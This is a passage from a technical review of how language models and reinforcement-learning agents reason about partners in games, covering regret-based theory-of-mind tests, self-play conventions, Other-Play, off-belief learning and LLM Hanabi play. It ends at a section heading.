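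Van Duijn and colleagues list three possible explanations for the gap between predicting and acting. The model may lack the capacity, it may have the capacity but not use it unprompted, or it may represent what others believe without those representations being connected to how it chooses actions. They see some support for the second explanation in an experiment where asking a model to predict its partner's move first improved coordination. Mixtral's improvement in rock, paper, scissors also fits this explanation, but it still lost heavily, so prompting is not always enough. To separate the second explanation from the third, they suggest altering a model's internal representation of a partner's belief during a game such as Hanabi and seeing whether its play changes. They know of nobody who has done this.

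### When the partner reacts

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses partners that follow a fixed rule so that every model it compares faces the same behaviour. But most people don't repeat one move regardless of what happens, so Riemer and colleagues also tested partners who react. In the prisoner's dilemma, the reactive partner played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's previous move.

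Their appendix does not separately define the best response to such a partner, so the general definition applies. The best response is the policy that earns the most points over all 100 rounds, given how the partner will react. If tit-for-tat opens by cooperating, the best response is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 99 × 8 + 10 = 802 points, or 8.02 per round.

A player who predicts every move correctly and always picks the best reply to it will defect every time. This player has a perfect literal score but earns only 10 + 99 × 5 = 505 points, which is 2.97 fewer per round than the best response would earn. To do well, the player also needs to predict how the partner would react to moves it has not yet made. The definition of expected loss in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) accounts for this by averaging over whole histories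 in which each choice can depend on everything before it.

Riemer and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with these partners. It is a "reasoning model", which writes out a long chain of thought before answering. ("Distill" means it was trained on a larger model's output.) Against partners who repeated one move, it was the best language model they tested. It lost 0.074 per round in rock, paper, scissors, less than the tabular learner, and 0.126 and 0.121 in the other two games. But it predicted only 63.7% of its partners' moves in rock, paper, scissors, and would have lost 0.544 per round if it had acted on those predictions. So a model can play well while answering poorly about its partner, or the reverse.

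The model's results against reactive partners varied widely. In the battle of the sexes, where the partner repeated the model's last choice, the model lost only 0.045 per round. That partner is easy to exploit, since anyone who keeps choosing their favourite event will get it from the second round on. In rock, paper, scissors, the partner played whatever would have beaten the model's last move. A player who notices this can win every round, but the model lost 0.906 per round, close to the result of random play.

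Riemer and colleagues report that the distilled model lost 4.789 per round against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. This cannot be right under the payoffs they give. The least anyone can earn against tit-for-tat is about 5.00 per round, so the largest possible loss is about 3.02. Their results for other models fit within that limit. Llama-3 lost between 2.44 and 2.77 depending on the prompt, which is close to the loss from constant defection. Mistral Large 2 lost 2.66 when it reasoned step by step but only 0.42 when its prompt also contained three worked examples. Models of that generation clearly struggled with tit-for-tat, but it is uncertain how badly the distilled model did.

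### Does a table of counts have a theory of mind?

The tabular learner beat nearly every language model in these experiments, even though it has no concept of a belief, an intention or even another player. Someone might reasonably object that a test it passes cannot be a test of theory of mind.

Riemer and colleagues reply that a capability should be defined by the problem it solves, separately from the method used to solve it. They use "theory of mind" to describe behaviour. They argue that requiring an explicit model of the partner would make sense only if such a model allowed behaviour that was otherwise impossible. In reinforcement learning it does not, because methods with and without an explicit model can express the same policies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an example from repeated games. A method called LOLA gave agents an explicit model of how their opponents learn, so that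 they could influence that learning. A later method, M-FOS, achieved such influence without an explicit model.

This reply works as a defence of the definition, but two methods that can express the same policies may still differ in how fast they learn and how they handle new situations. Suppose a program only counts how often Maxi goes to each place, and it has seen him fetch his chocolate from the cupboard every afternoon. If his mother moves the chocolate to the drawer while he is out, the program correctly predicts that he will go to the cupboard. If he watches her move it, the program makes the same prediction and is wrong. An observer who keeps track of what Maxi has seen gets both cases right the first time. Regret can reveal this difference, but only in a task where the partner's knowledge changes along the way. Low regret against a partner who always plays rock shows that the learner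 has adapted to a habit, but it isn't evidence about whether the learner tracks beliefs.

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) used opponents that have beliefs researchers can inspect. The players repeat a two-option game of hide-and-seek, and the seeker wins by matching the hider's choice. The opponents are programs that update an explicit estimate of what the other player will do next. Xie and colleagues could therefore score a model separately on its results, its predictions and its estimate of the opponent's beliefs.

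OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions when it had only the record of play. This rose to 96.3% when Xie and colleagues also told it what the opponent believed. When it had to infer those beliefs from the record, it was less accurate than always giving the same answer. Llama-2 could predict its opponent's next move but did not use the prediction, whereas GPT-5.4 used information about its opponent well but had trouble inferring it. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, since predicting a move that never changes is far easier than inferring a shifting belief.

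Training on examples of good moves improved play without producing reliable predictions. As seeker, one version of a small Qwen model from Alibaba went from −13.5 to +2.3 points per 50-round match. A related version also played better after training, but its estimates of the opponent's next action were worse than always saying 50%. The prediction test covered only six matches.

### Why not simply play the equilibrium?

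Picking rock, paper and scissors equally often is the game's equilibrium strategy, and no opponent can beat it on average. Some game theorists would say that an AI system should aim for this kind of safety, and on that view Llama-2 was playing correctly.

A measure called exploitability makes the disagreement precise. For a two-player zero-sum game with payoff matrix $A$, in which the players choose their moves with probabilities $p$ and $q$, *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) defines it as

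$\left[\max_i (Aq)_i - p^\top A q\right] + \left[p^\top A q - \min_j (p^\top A)_j\right]$

The first bracket is how much the first player could gain by switching to the best response, which is functional regret for a single round. The second is how much the opponent could gain by switching. If the first player chooses at random and the opponent always plays rock, the brackets are 1 and 0. If the first player always plays paper instead, they are 0 and 2, because the opponent could turn a certain loss into a certain win by switching to scissors. Both brackets must be zero at equilibrium, but Riemer and colleagues count only the first.

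They accept that equilibrium play is the right goal in a closed system where every agent is an AI. But people and imperfect AI systems do not play equilibrium strategies, and an agent that ignores this misses reward it could have earned. They add that people will probably welcome adaptation from a system that works with them and resent it from one that competes with them, which is another reason to measure how well AI systems can adapt. The case for equilibrium is even weaker in a game with a shared reward, where equilibrium play guarantees no minimum result.

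The best current models play close to equilibrium even in games they have never seen. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generated new two-player betting games and had twelve models play over 40,000 matches. The models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which joined in September 2026. On 27 games with exact solutions, the frontier models did as well as the equilibrium strategy, and weaker ones lost to it. Against fixed programs, models earned about 0.7 chips more per game when they could read the program's strategy. But they kept no memory from one deal to the next, so they had almost no information from which to learn about an opponent. Under those conditions, Shadarevian and colleagues found that reasoning about the opponent did not yet improve the models' results.

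### Tests with richer tasks

In some newer tests, models cooperate or compete through language. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition with 944 AI agents from 76 teams. The agents played a three-player prisoner's dilemma with conversation; Colonel Blotto, in which players divide troops between battlefields; the word game Codenames; and Secret Mafia, in which a hidden minority tries to eliminate the rest. The competition ranked agents only by their results, so the ranking cannot separate skill at predicting other players from skill at responding to them.

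It cannot always separate skill from following the rules, either. In the final stage, 38.6% of Codenames games ended because someone gave an illegal clue, and half of the Secret Mafia games contained at least one error. The prisoner's dilemma, which has two simple moves, had no errors. *MINDGAMES* warns that an agent could rise in the Secret Mafia rankings by staying in the game while its opponents made mistakes.

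Riemer and colleagues concede that reinforcement learning would easily fix the failures in their games, and the competition suggests that such training can also help in harder ones. In the track that combined the other three games, a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, trained this way, finished ahead of entries that relied on prompting OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. Adding components for social reasoning without training was less successful. In Secret Mafia, one team's agent had a win rate of 25%, which fell to 16.7% when the team added a component for memory and deduction, then rose to 45% after they trained the agent on examples from a stronger model. In Colonel Blotto, a network with only 6.8 million weights, which is not a language model, won 78.4% of its games. Like the tabular learner, it shows that an agent can win a particular game without any general understanding of other people.

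*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu et al., 2026) measured both skills on the same tasks. Agents move around a simulated house, each with access to certain rooms, some private information and a limited number of messages. The team might have to put a bowl on a particular table when only one agent knows which table. The team succeeds if the objects end up in the right state. Afterwards, each agent answers questions about what another agent knows. To make sure the tasks are physically possible, Juneja and colleagues kept only those that agents could complete when everyone had all the information.

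Their headline result is that none of the seven models solved any of the harder tasks in all three attempts, while the models answered 45.0% of the questions about beliefs correctly. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first requires success in every attempt and the second is an average over single attempts. The table uses single attempts throughout, and its last row averages the seven models.

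| Model | Standard tasks: solved | Standard tasks: belief questions | Hard tasks: solved | Hard tasks: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
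| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| **Average** | **18.7%** | **19.1%** | **5.2%** | **45.0%** |

On the hard tasks the gap is still large, at 5% against 45%. On the standard tasks it disappears on average, and both Gemini models, from Google, were better at acting than at answering. (The last three models have incomplete runs, and missing attempts count as failures.)

How Juneja and colleagues made the tasks explains part of this gap. A program wrote new tasks after seeing examples. Three current models had failed most of these examples, and the share of failures was higher for the hard set. This method favored tasks that are hard to carry out, but it did not similarly favor hard belief questions. The belief questions seem to be easier in the hard set, where the average score on them was more than double that in the standard set. The hard set therefore shows that on some tasks,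 models can say what a partner knows and still fail to coordinate, but the size of the gap depends on how the designers chose the tasks.

Juneja and colleagues also read through 40 failures and attributed 37 of them to poor coordination over who knew what. In one case, an agent knew the right cabinet but told its partners only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. In another, only one agent knew which table to use. It first messaged someone it could not reach, then sent an irrelevant message to the partner who needed to know.

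## Why agents trained with copies of themselves fail with strangers

The language models in these tests had to coordinate without having practised together. Agents trained by reinforcement learning get far more practice, often billions of moves, but nearly all of it is with copies of themselves. They learn to coordinate very well with those copies, but often do very badly with anyone else.

### How self-play produces a private code

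In self-play, one learning algorithm controls all the players. It plays a game, makes the moves that led to a good score more likely, makes the others less likely, and repeats. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write the goal for two players as

$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$

where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies and $J$ is their expected total reward. The formula contains no partner from outside the team.

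Suppose two Hanabi agents start by moving at random. By chance, a hint about green comes slightly more often when the partner's newest card is playable, and the partner sometimes plays that card. The team scores, so the algorithm strengthens both habits. Each habit makes the other more useful, and eventually "green" means "play your newest card". In another training run, "green" might mean "discard your oldest card". Both codes can earn the same score, so the reward doesn't favor either.

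Researchers detect such codes with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. The runs may differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the algorithm's random choices. Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with a leading self-play method called SAD, using four slightly different networks. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. One agent hinted at a particular colour to make its partner discard its first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

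### The lever game

The goal of zero-shot coordination is to work well with a new partner from the first game. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two strangers who must each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they get a reward of 1.0 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they get nothing. The levers have no names or agreed order, so the strangers can't coordinate by both choosing "the first one".

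A self-play agent learns to pull one of the 1.0 levers every time, because that gets the maximum reward with a copy of itself. Two separately trained agents each settle on one of these nine levers at random, so they match with probability 1/9 and get an average reward of 0.11. They would have got 0.9 if both had chosen the odd lever, which would still be the better choice if its reward were just 0.12. The odd lever is the only one that each agent can single out without knowing how the other labels the levers, but successful self-play never chooses it.

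People often solve such problems with shared associations, as when two friends who lose each other in New York both think of the same landmark. The strict version of zero-shot coordination rules out shared associations. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) train agents to look at the same prominent objects, which gives them something similar, and report better coordination with unfamiliar partners.

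### Other-Play

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, changes the training goal to

$\max_{\pi} \; \frac{1}{|\Phi|} \sum_{\phi \in \Phi} J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of the game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged, and $|\Phi|$ is their number. The agent therefore maximises its average reward over all relabellings of its partner. During training, each agent sees the game under its own random relabelling. In the lever game, a relabelling can swap any of the nine equal levers but must keep the 0.9 lever fixed. An agent that always picks the same 1.0 lever now earns only 0.11 on average in training, so it learns to choose the 0.9 lever.

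In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues' Other-Play method relabels the five colours. Agents then can't rely on a code in which "green" means "play your newest card", because a hint that one agent sends as green may reach the other as blue. The hint still identifies the right cards, since their colours are relabelled too. Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. An extra training task, in which agents predicted whether their own cards were playable, raised it to 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. The extra task alone therefore helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, even though it has nothing to do with unfamiliar partners.

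Other-Play assumes that the designers know the game's symmetries and that the partner was also trained with Other-Play. An Other-Play agent scores nothing with a self-play agent that always pulls one of the 1.0 levers, however often they play. Two Other-Play agents can also fail to coordinate. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a game with two levers and two rounds. Players who choose the same lever in the first round can match again if both repeat their choice or both switch. Neither rule favours a particular lever, so Other-Play can produce either, but an agent that repeats will not match one that switches. In Hanabi, one Other-Play agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that stays the same however the colours are relabelled.

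### Off-belief learning

A second method controls how agents interpret each other's actions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Off-Belief Learning* with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and earn 0.5 points.

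Self-play agents use the light to signal which animal it is, but "on" means cat in some runs and dog in others. Separately trained partners therefore win 10 points if they learned the same meaning and lose 10 if they didn't.

In off-belief learning, an agent assumes that all past actions came from a fixed policy $\pi_0$ and that all future actions will come from $\pi_1$, the policy it is learning. It values its position as

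$\sum_{\tau} V^{\pi_1}(\tau) \, P(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi_0)$

where $\tau^i$ is what agent $i$ has seen and done, $P(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi_0)$ is how likely the full history $\tau$ would be if everyone had followed $\pi_0$ so far, and $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the reward to expect from there if everyone follows $\pi_1$.

Suppose $\pi_0$ is random. When Bob sees the light on, he reasons that a random Alice would have been equally likely to turn it on for either animal. A guess is then worth 0 on average, so he declines and takes 0.5. Alice expects him to decline, so using the light would earn 0.5. Ending the game would earn 1, but removing the wall would earn 10 − 5 = 5, so she removes it. She treats only the past as random. If she also expected Bob to act randomly from now on, removing the wall would be pointless and she would end the game.

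Because $\pi_0$ is fixed, a signal's meaning cannot change during training. In turn-based games, we can then work out the best policy backwards from the last move, and Hu and colleagues prove that this policy is unique. In Hanabi, agents trained with this first level of off-belief learning take hints literally. They still average 20.92 points with copies of themselves and 20.85 with agents from other training runs, without relying on conventions.

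Repeating the method with the level-1 policy as the new $\pi_0$ produces a level-2 agent. This agent assumes that its partner tends to share useful facts, so it can read more into a hint, as Ben did when he asked why Ann had spent a token on his card. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi, including those with three unfamiliar bots. Rank Bot, an Other-Play agent, signals mainly through ranks. Color Bot signals through colours, and Clone Bot imitates recorded human games.

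| Agent | Copy of itself | Other runs | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

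Other-Play does well with Rank Bot, which comes from the same set of training runs, and badly with Color Bot. Off-belief learning gives more even results. It interprets a partner's past actions as if $\pi_0$ had taken them. This is a cautious assumption at level 1, but the partner can still read a convention into the agent's hints.

Hu and colleagues connect the higher levels with theory of mind because each level adds a step of reasoning about what a partner's action implies. However, training fixes the number of steps and their content, so the agent interprets every partner the same way and cannot notice when one hints differently.

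### Varied partners and more randomness

Researchers can also train an agent with a population of partners who play in different ways. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) explains that the agent learns to choose actions that earn the most on average across the population. This works if the real partner resembles one of the training partners, but Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, note that it is unclear how to build a population that covers everyone an agent might meet. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, find that varied partners often aren't enough, and they also vary the environment by blocking off parts of it. Unlike the other methods, training with varied partners can reward an agent for telling its partners apart, as it did for the soup-making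 agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues.

Plain self-play can also produce compatible agents if they act more randomly while they learn. Training algorithms often include a bonus for randomness, or entropy, so that agents keep trying different moves. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) compared two sizes of this bonus in Hanabi. After training, the agents always made their most probable move. In two-player games, agents trained with the smaller bonus averaged 24.51 points with copies of themselves and 15.45 with agents from other training runs (cross-play). With a bonus five times as large, they averaged 24.48 and 24.45. In four-player games, the larger bonus raised the cross-play score from 0.31 to 24.10.

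A private code increases reward only if the partner responds to it reliably. When both agents keep acting partly at random, a small accidental habit adds too little reward for training to reinforce it. Forkel and colleagues prove, for an idealised version of the algorithm, that above some level of randomness every run reaches the same policy, and that this policy respects all the game's symmetries without anyone having to list them.

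But too much randomness can make good coordination impossible to learn. If removing the wall in the guessing game takes 8 points off the score, it is still the best option, because it yields 2 points and ending the game yields only 1. But Alice learns to end the game, because a partly random Bob might guess wrong even after seeing the animal. The method also failed in Yokai, another cooperative card game, where agents became compatible only once they were too random to play well.

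### R3D2, a Hanabi agent that reads text

Vaithilingam Sudhakar and colleagues trained their agent, R3D2, by self-play but changed how it represents the game. A standard Hanabi agent receives a string of ones and zeros and chooses from a fixed list of moves. Adding a player changes both, so an agent trained for two players cannot simply join a game of three. R3D2 reads a short text that lists the tokens, the stacks, the other players' cards, and what it knows about its own. Its moves are also text, such as "reveal blue 2", which tells player 2 which of their cards are blue.

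R3D2 uses two layers of TinyBERT, a small language model, to turn the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. One branch of the network does this for the situation and another for each possible move, and both have a memory of earlier turns. The design builds on an older method that calculates the value of a move as

$Q(s, a) = f(s)^\top g(a)$

where $f(s)$ is the embedding of the situation, $g(a)$ is the embedding of the move and $Q$ is the total reward the agent can expect after making it. R3D2 multiplies the two embeddings number by number and passes the result through further layers to get $Q$. Since it values moves one at a time, it can handle any number of them. The researchers trained some versions on a single team size and one version, R3D2-M, on games with two to five players at once.

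The cross-play test compared R3D2 with plain self-play, Other-Play and level-4 off-belief learning. Three agents per method were trained with different seeds, and every possible two-player team played 1,000 games. Self-play and Other-Play agents did worse with other runs of their own method than with copies of themselves, while R3D2 agents did about equally well with both. R3D2's cross-play score fell in larger teams but stayed above 15.

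R3D2 also played better with partners trained by other methods. It scored higher with off-belief agents than the self-play and Other-Play agents did. The two-player version of R3D2 did better than the off-belief agents when paired with plain self-play agents. R3D2-M did better still with agents trained by other methods, perhaps because different team sizes had exposed it to more varied play.

Vaithilingam Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that text helps because the descriptions of two situations that differ only in colour are the same except for a few words. What the agent learns about red cards therefore carries over easily to blue ones, which makes it harder for a single colour to acquire a private meaning. A version that read text but chose from a fixed list of moves did better in cross-play than the standard agent but worse than R3D2, so the text actions helped too. However, three runs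 give only three pairs of separately trained agents, and all three agents started from the same pretrained TinyBERT, which may have made them more likely to develop the same conventions.

### Robustness without knowing the partner

R3D2 trained only by playing with itself, which gave it little pressure to learn about individual partners. Its memory might let it pick up a partner's habits during a game, but nothing in training specifically rewarded this. Its results therefore show that an agent can become more robust to strangers through a better representation of the game, without inferring anything about the particular stranger. Other-Play also makes an agent more robust without such inference. A person might find the 0.9 lever by thinking about how a stranger would reason, but Other-Play's designers did that thinking themselves and built the result into the training.

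Regret measures how far such an agent's score falls below that of the best response to its partner. Suppose Bob always takes "on" to mean cat and "off" to mean dog. Alice's best response is to use the light, which earns 10 points. An Alice trained by level-1 off-belief learning removes the wall every time and earns 5, so her regret is 5 points per game, even after a hundred games with the same Bob.

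Some failures with strangers have little to do with conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the guessing game in which Alice presses one of many buttons, and an odd- or even-numbered bulb lights up depending on the animal. Whichever button she presses, Bob can identify the animal from whether the bulb's number is odd or even. Self-play agents still fail with new partners, because each Bob has learned to interpret only the bulbs that his own Alice lights.

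They found the same problem in Overcooked, the soup-making game. They collected situations that arose when separately trained agents played together, then trained agents from those starting points, still pairing each agent only with copies of itself. The cross-play score rose from 59 to 140 in one kitchen and from 138 to 193 in another. Much of the apparent failure to understand the partner was difficulty handling unfamiliar situations.

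Good cross-play between runs of one method is also weak evidence that agents will play well with other strangers. Chirra and colleagues paired Hanabi agents with bots trained on human games. Self-play agents trained with high randomness averaged 24.43 points with each other but only 11.64 with these bots. Agents trained with less randomness, whose cross-play was much worse, averaged 13.60 with the bots. Level-4 off-belief agents averaged 19.70 with them, but only 5.19 with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, likewise found that off-belief agents did poorly with self-play agents trained by other methods.

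### Agents that adjust during the game

In some of the kitchens that Gessler and colleagues designed for OvercookedV2, no fixed policy can coordinate with every partner, so the agents have to agree on a code as they play. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) train agents to infer the location and habits of a partner who is often out of view. In *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) have a language model predict the partner's actions from the record of play, then use those predictions to plan. Both methods generally did better with unfamiliar partners than the alternatives tested.

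The best results in OvercookedV2 come from programs written by language models. Chirra and colleagues gave each model the rules and up to two hours to write, test and revise a program that plays the game. The model could test its program only with copies of that program, but was told that the aim was to work with independently written partners. The finished program played without the model's help. In one kitchen that requires a new code, self-play agents averaged 145 with copies of themselves and −81 with agents from other training runs. Other-Play agents averaged −3 with agents from other runs. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 172 with one another. Programs written by models from different companies also worked together.

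Some of these programs signal the convention they will use, detect when the partner departs from it and switch to another. They come closer to functional theory of mind than the other methods in Hanabi do, since the same program acts differently with different partners. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge the models share from their training may help. But memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the result, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens and its programs still beat all the earlier zero-shot methods.

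Language models do much worse when they simply choose a move in the cat-and-dog game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any code would be arbitrary, then decided that "on" usually means cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 described the opposite code as natural. Newer models are not reliably better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removes the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It usually turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the signal.

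Hayler and colleagues then gave both players the same written principles for coordinating with strangers. The models consistently chose to remove the wall, but this solution, like Other-Play, depends on both sides adopting the same rule beforehand.

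## Language models as players and learners in cooperative games

Written principles steer a language model without changing it. Researchers have also tried to make language models better partners by training them on an expert's moves, by giving them more information about the game, and by rewarding good moves or good results. Much of this work uses Hanabi.

### Copying an expert

Vaithilingam Sudhakar trained small language models on games that an off-belief agent had played with itself, keeping only games that scored above 20. A template turned each position into text, and the model had to give the agent's next move. Because one discard was so common in these games that the models learned to overuse it, the final training set had 2,200 examples of each of the 20 possible moves.

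BERT and DistilBERT, two small models that pick from a fixed list of moves, averaged about 10 points out of 25, with a best game of 23. A version of GPT-2 that writes its move as text averaged about 4.5, although it predicted the expert's moves in unseen positions better than the other two did.

The models' first choice matched the expert's about 54% of the time, and the expert's move was among their top five more than 90% of the time. They still didn't play nearly as well as the expert, likely because mistakes accumulate. An imitator that plays a wrong card soon reaches positions that never came up in the expert's good games, so it has no example to follow. Larger versions of BERT did no better, and the scores stopped improving before the models had used all the data.

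An imperfect imitator can still be a useful teacher. Vaithilingam Sudhakar used DistilBERT to train a standard reinforcement learning agent called Rainbow with the loss

$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{TD} - \lambda_t \, \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sum_a \pi_{LM}(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$

The first term is the usual reinforcement learning loss. It measures how far the student's estimate of a move's value was from the reward that followed plus its estimate for the next position. The second term is the distillation loss, which is large when the student's policy $\pi$ gives a low probability to moves that the language model's policy $\pi_{LM}$ favours. Suppose the teacher gives one move a probability of 0.9. That move adds 2.07 to the sum if the student gives it 0.1, but only 0.09 if the student also gives it 0.9. The weight $\lambda_t$ sets how much the teacher's advice counts. (The proposal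 prints a plus sign before $\lambda_t$, but minimising that version would drive the student away from its teacher.)

The student only copied the teacher for the first 5 million steps, then learned from the game's rewards. It needed about a fifth as many samples as a Rainbow agent trained from scratch. This comparison counts only the student's own training, not that of the off-belief expert that originally supplied the knowledge.

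In the proposal's other study, GPT-2 suggested actions in single-player text adventures and a reinforcement learning agent chose among them. Training GPT-2 further on selected moves from the games raised the average score from 20.1% to 24.0% of the maximum. When GPT-2 chose actions by itself, its results were far from reasonable, so the reinforcement learning agent was doing most of the planning.

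### Prompting a general-purpose model

Large language models can play Hanabi without any special training if someone describes the position to them. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies, with ten games for each team size. They compared three prompts:

- **Watson** describes the current position, including the other players' cards and what hints have directly told each player.
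- **Sherlock** adds a program's deductions about what each card could still be. It also gives advice on strategy and tells the model to estimate probabilities before it moves.
- **Mycroft** leaves out the deductions. The model writes its own notes on what every player knows and receives them back on its next turn.

Suppose Ben holds a yellow 2 and a red 5, and Ann tells him which card is red. Watson records that the second card is red, and Sherlock adds that the first is not. With Mycroft, the other players have to work out for themselves what Ben now knows, and their notes may differ.

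With the Watson prompt, reasoning models generally averaged more than 13 points and non-reasoning models less than 10. The Sherlock prompt raised the scores of most reasoning models, and the best reached 15 to 18. It lowered the scores of all but one of the non-reasoning models, which tended to get confused when they had to calculate probabilities. Some mistakes were very basic. For example, one model expected to gain three points by playing a green 5 on a stack that had only reached 2.

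Experienced players score about 18 to 23, according to Ramesh and colleagues, who collected 80,699 games logged on the website BoardGameGeek. The best language models scored roughly the same as people did in the bottom quarter of these games. R3D2, the specialised agent that reads text, scores at least 20 when it plays with copies of itself in teams of up to four. The language models' scores are also somewhat inflated, because Ramesh and colleagues let a team keep its points after losing its last life, while the standard rules give it 0.

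The Mycroft prompt comes closest to what people do, and all four models that played with it did worse than with Sherlock. OpenAI's o3 scored about 1.2 points lower on average, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 3.7 points lower. As in the story about Maxi, a player has to keep track of who has learned what. Ramesh and colleagues had another model check the notes of o4-mini and Grok-3-mini, and it found many errors in both, though Grok-3-mini's notes were much better.

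One very low score can noticeably change an average over ten games. In one comparison, Grok-3-mini played the same five-player deal ten times with each prompt, averaging 16.1 with the Sherlock prompt and 12.2 with the Watson prompt. The Watson average would have been 13.2 without one game that ended with 3 points. Results also vary between research groups. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6 in two-player games in an earlier benchmark, while Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 with their simplest prompt.

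They also tested mixed teams with one Grok-3-mini player and one to four o4-mini players. With the Mycroft prompt, Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 with copies of itself and o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. Self-play agents, by contrast, score far worse with unfamiliar partners. These models had not played together long enough to develop a private code that a new partner wouldn't understand. But the result doesn't show that either model adapted to the other, since a player that makes fewer mistakes would raise a team's score anyway. It also comes from only one pair of models.

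### Understanding a hint and scoring points

In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain hints during five-player games. When Ann hints to Ben, she writes down why she chose the hint and how she expects him to interpret it. Ben writes down what he thinks she meant. Another language model then scores how well Ben's interpretation matches Ann's reason (first-order theory of mind) and how well Ann predicted his interpretation (second-order).

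Across 14 models, first-order scores correlated with points in the game at 0.76, and second-order scores at 0.58. Liang and colleagues conclude that understanding a partner's reasons matters more for cooperation than predicting how the partner will understand one's own. The correlations can't establish this, because a generally more capable model is likely to be better at both explaining hints and playing cards. Understanding is also not enough by itself. Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B had almost the same first-order score (72.6 and 72.5 out of 100), but Qwen's game score was nearly five times as high.

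Liang and colleagues give the game's maximum score as 25 points but report an average of 30.00 for DeepSeek-R1, on what they call a 100-point scale. They probably multiplied the points by 4, since every highest and lowest score they list is a multiple of 4. In that case, DeepSeek-R1's average, the best they report, was 7.5 out of 25.

Explicit reasoning about teammates can also make play less reliable. Ramesh and colleagues tried a system in which several copies of a model advised the one choosing the move. One adviser had to infer the teammates' intentions from their past moves. In two-player games, its speculation led to one score of 23 but several below 10, so the researchers removed that adviser.

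Newer models have since overtaken all of these. *The Convention Gap* (2026) paired newer models, including GPT-5.4, with a different kind of Hanabi agent, and these mixed teams averaged 8.8 points and reached at most 19. The game differed from standard Hanabi in two rules and some games ended early, so these scores are not comparable with scores from full games. Hayler and colleagues tested language models on a smaller, 3×3 version of Hanabi and found that most failures came from mismatched assumptions about conventions. Often the player who received a hint assumed that every hinted card was meant to be played, but the player who gave the hint had not followed that rule. Better notes would not prevent this mistake, since both players may know exactly what the hint said.

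The models did better in Hint-Guess, another game that Hayler and colleagues tested, where the meanings of the available hints can guide the players. The models matched human players and used the same strategies, including working out what a partner implied by choosing one hint over another. They can therefore make this kind of inference, at least when the game provides clues about how to read a hint.

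### Learning from another model's ratings

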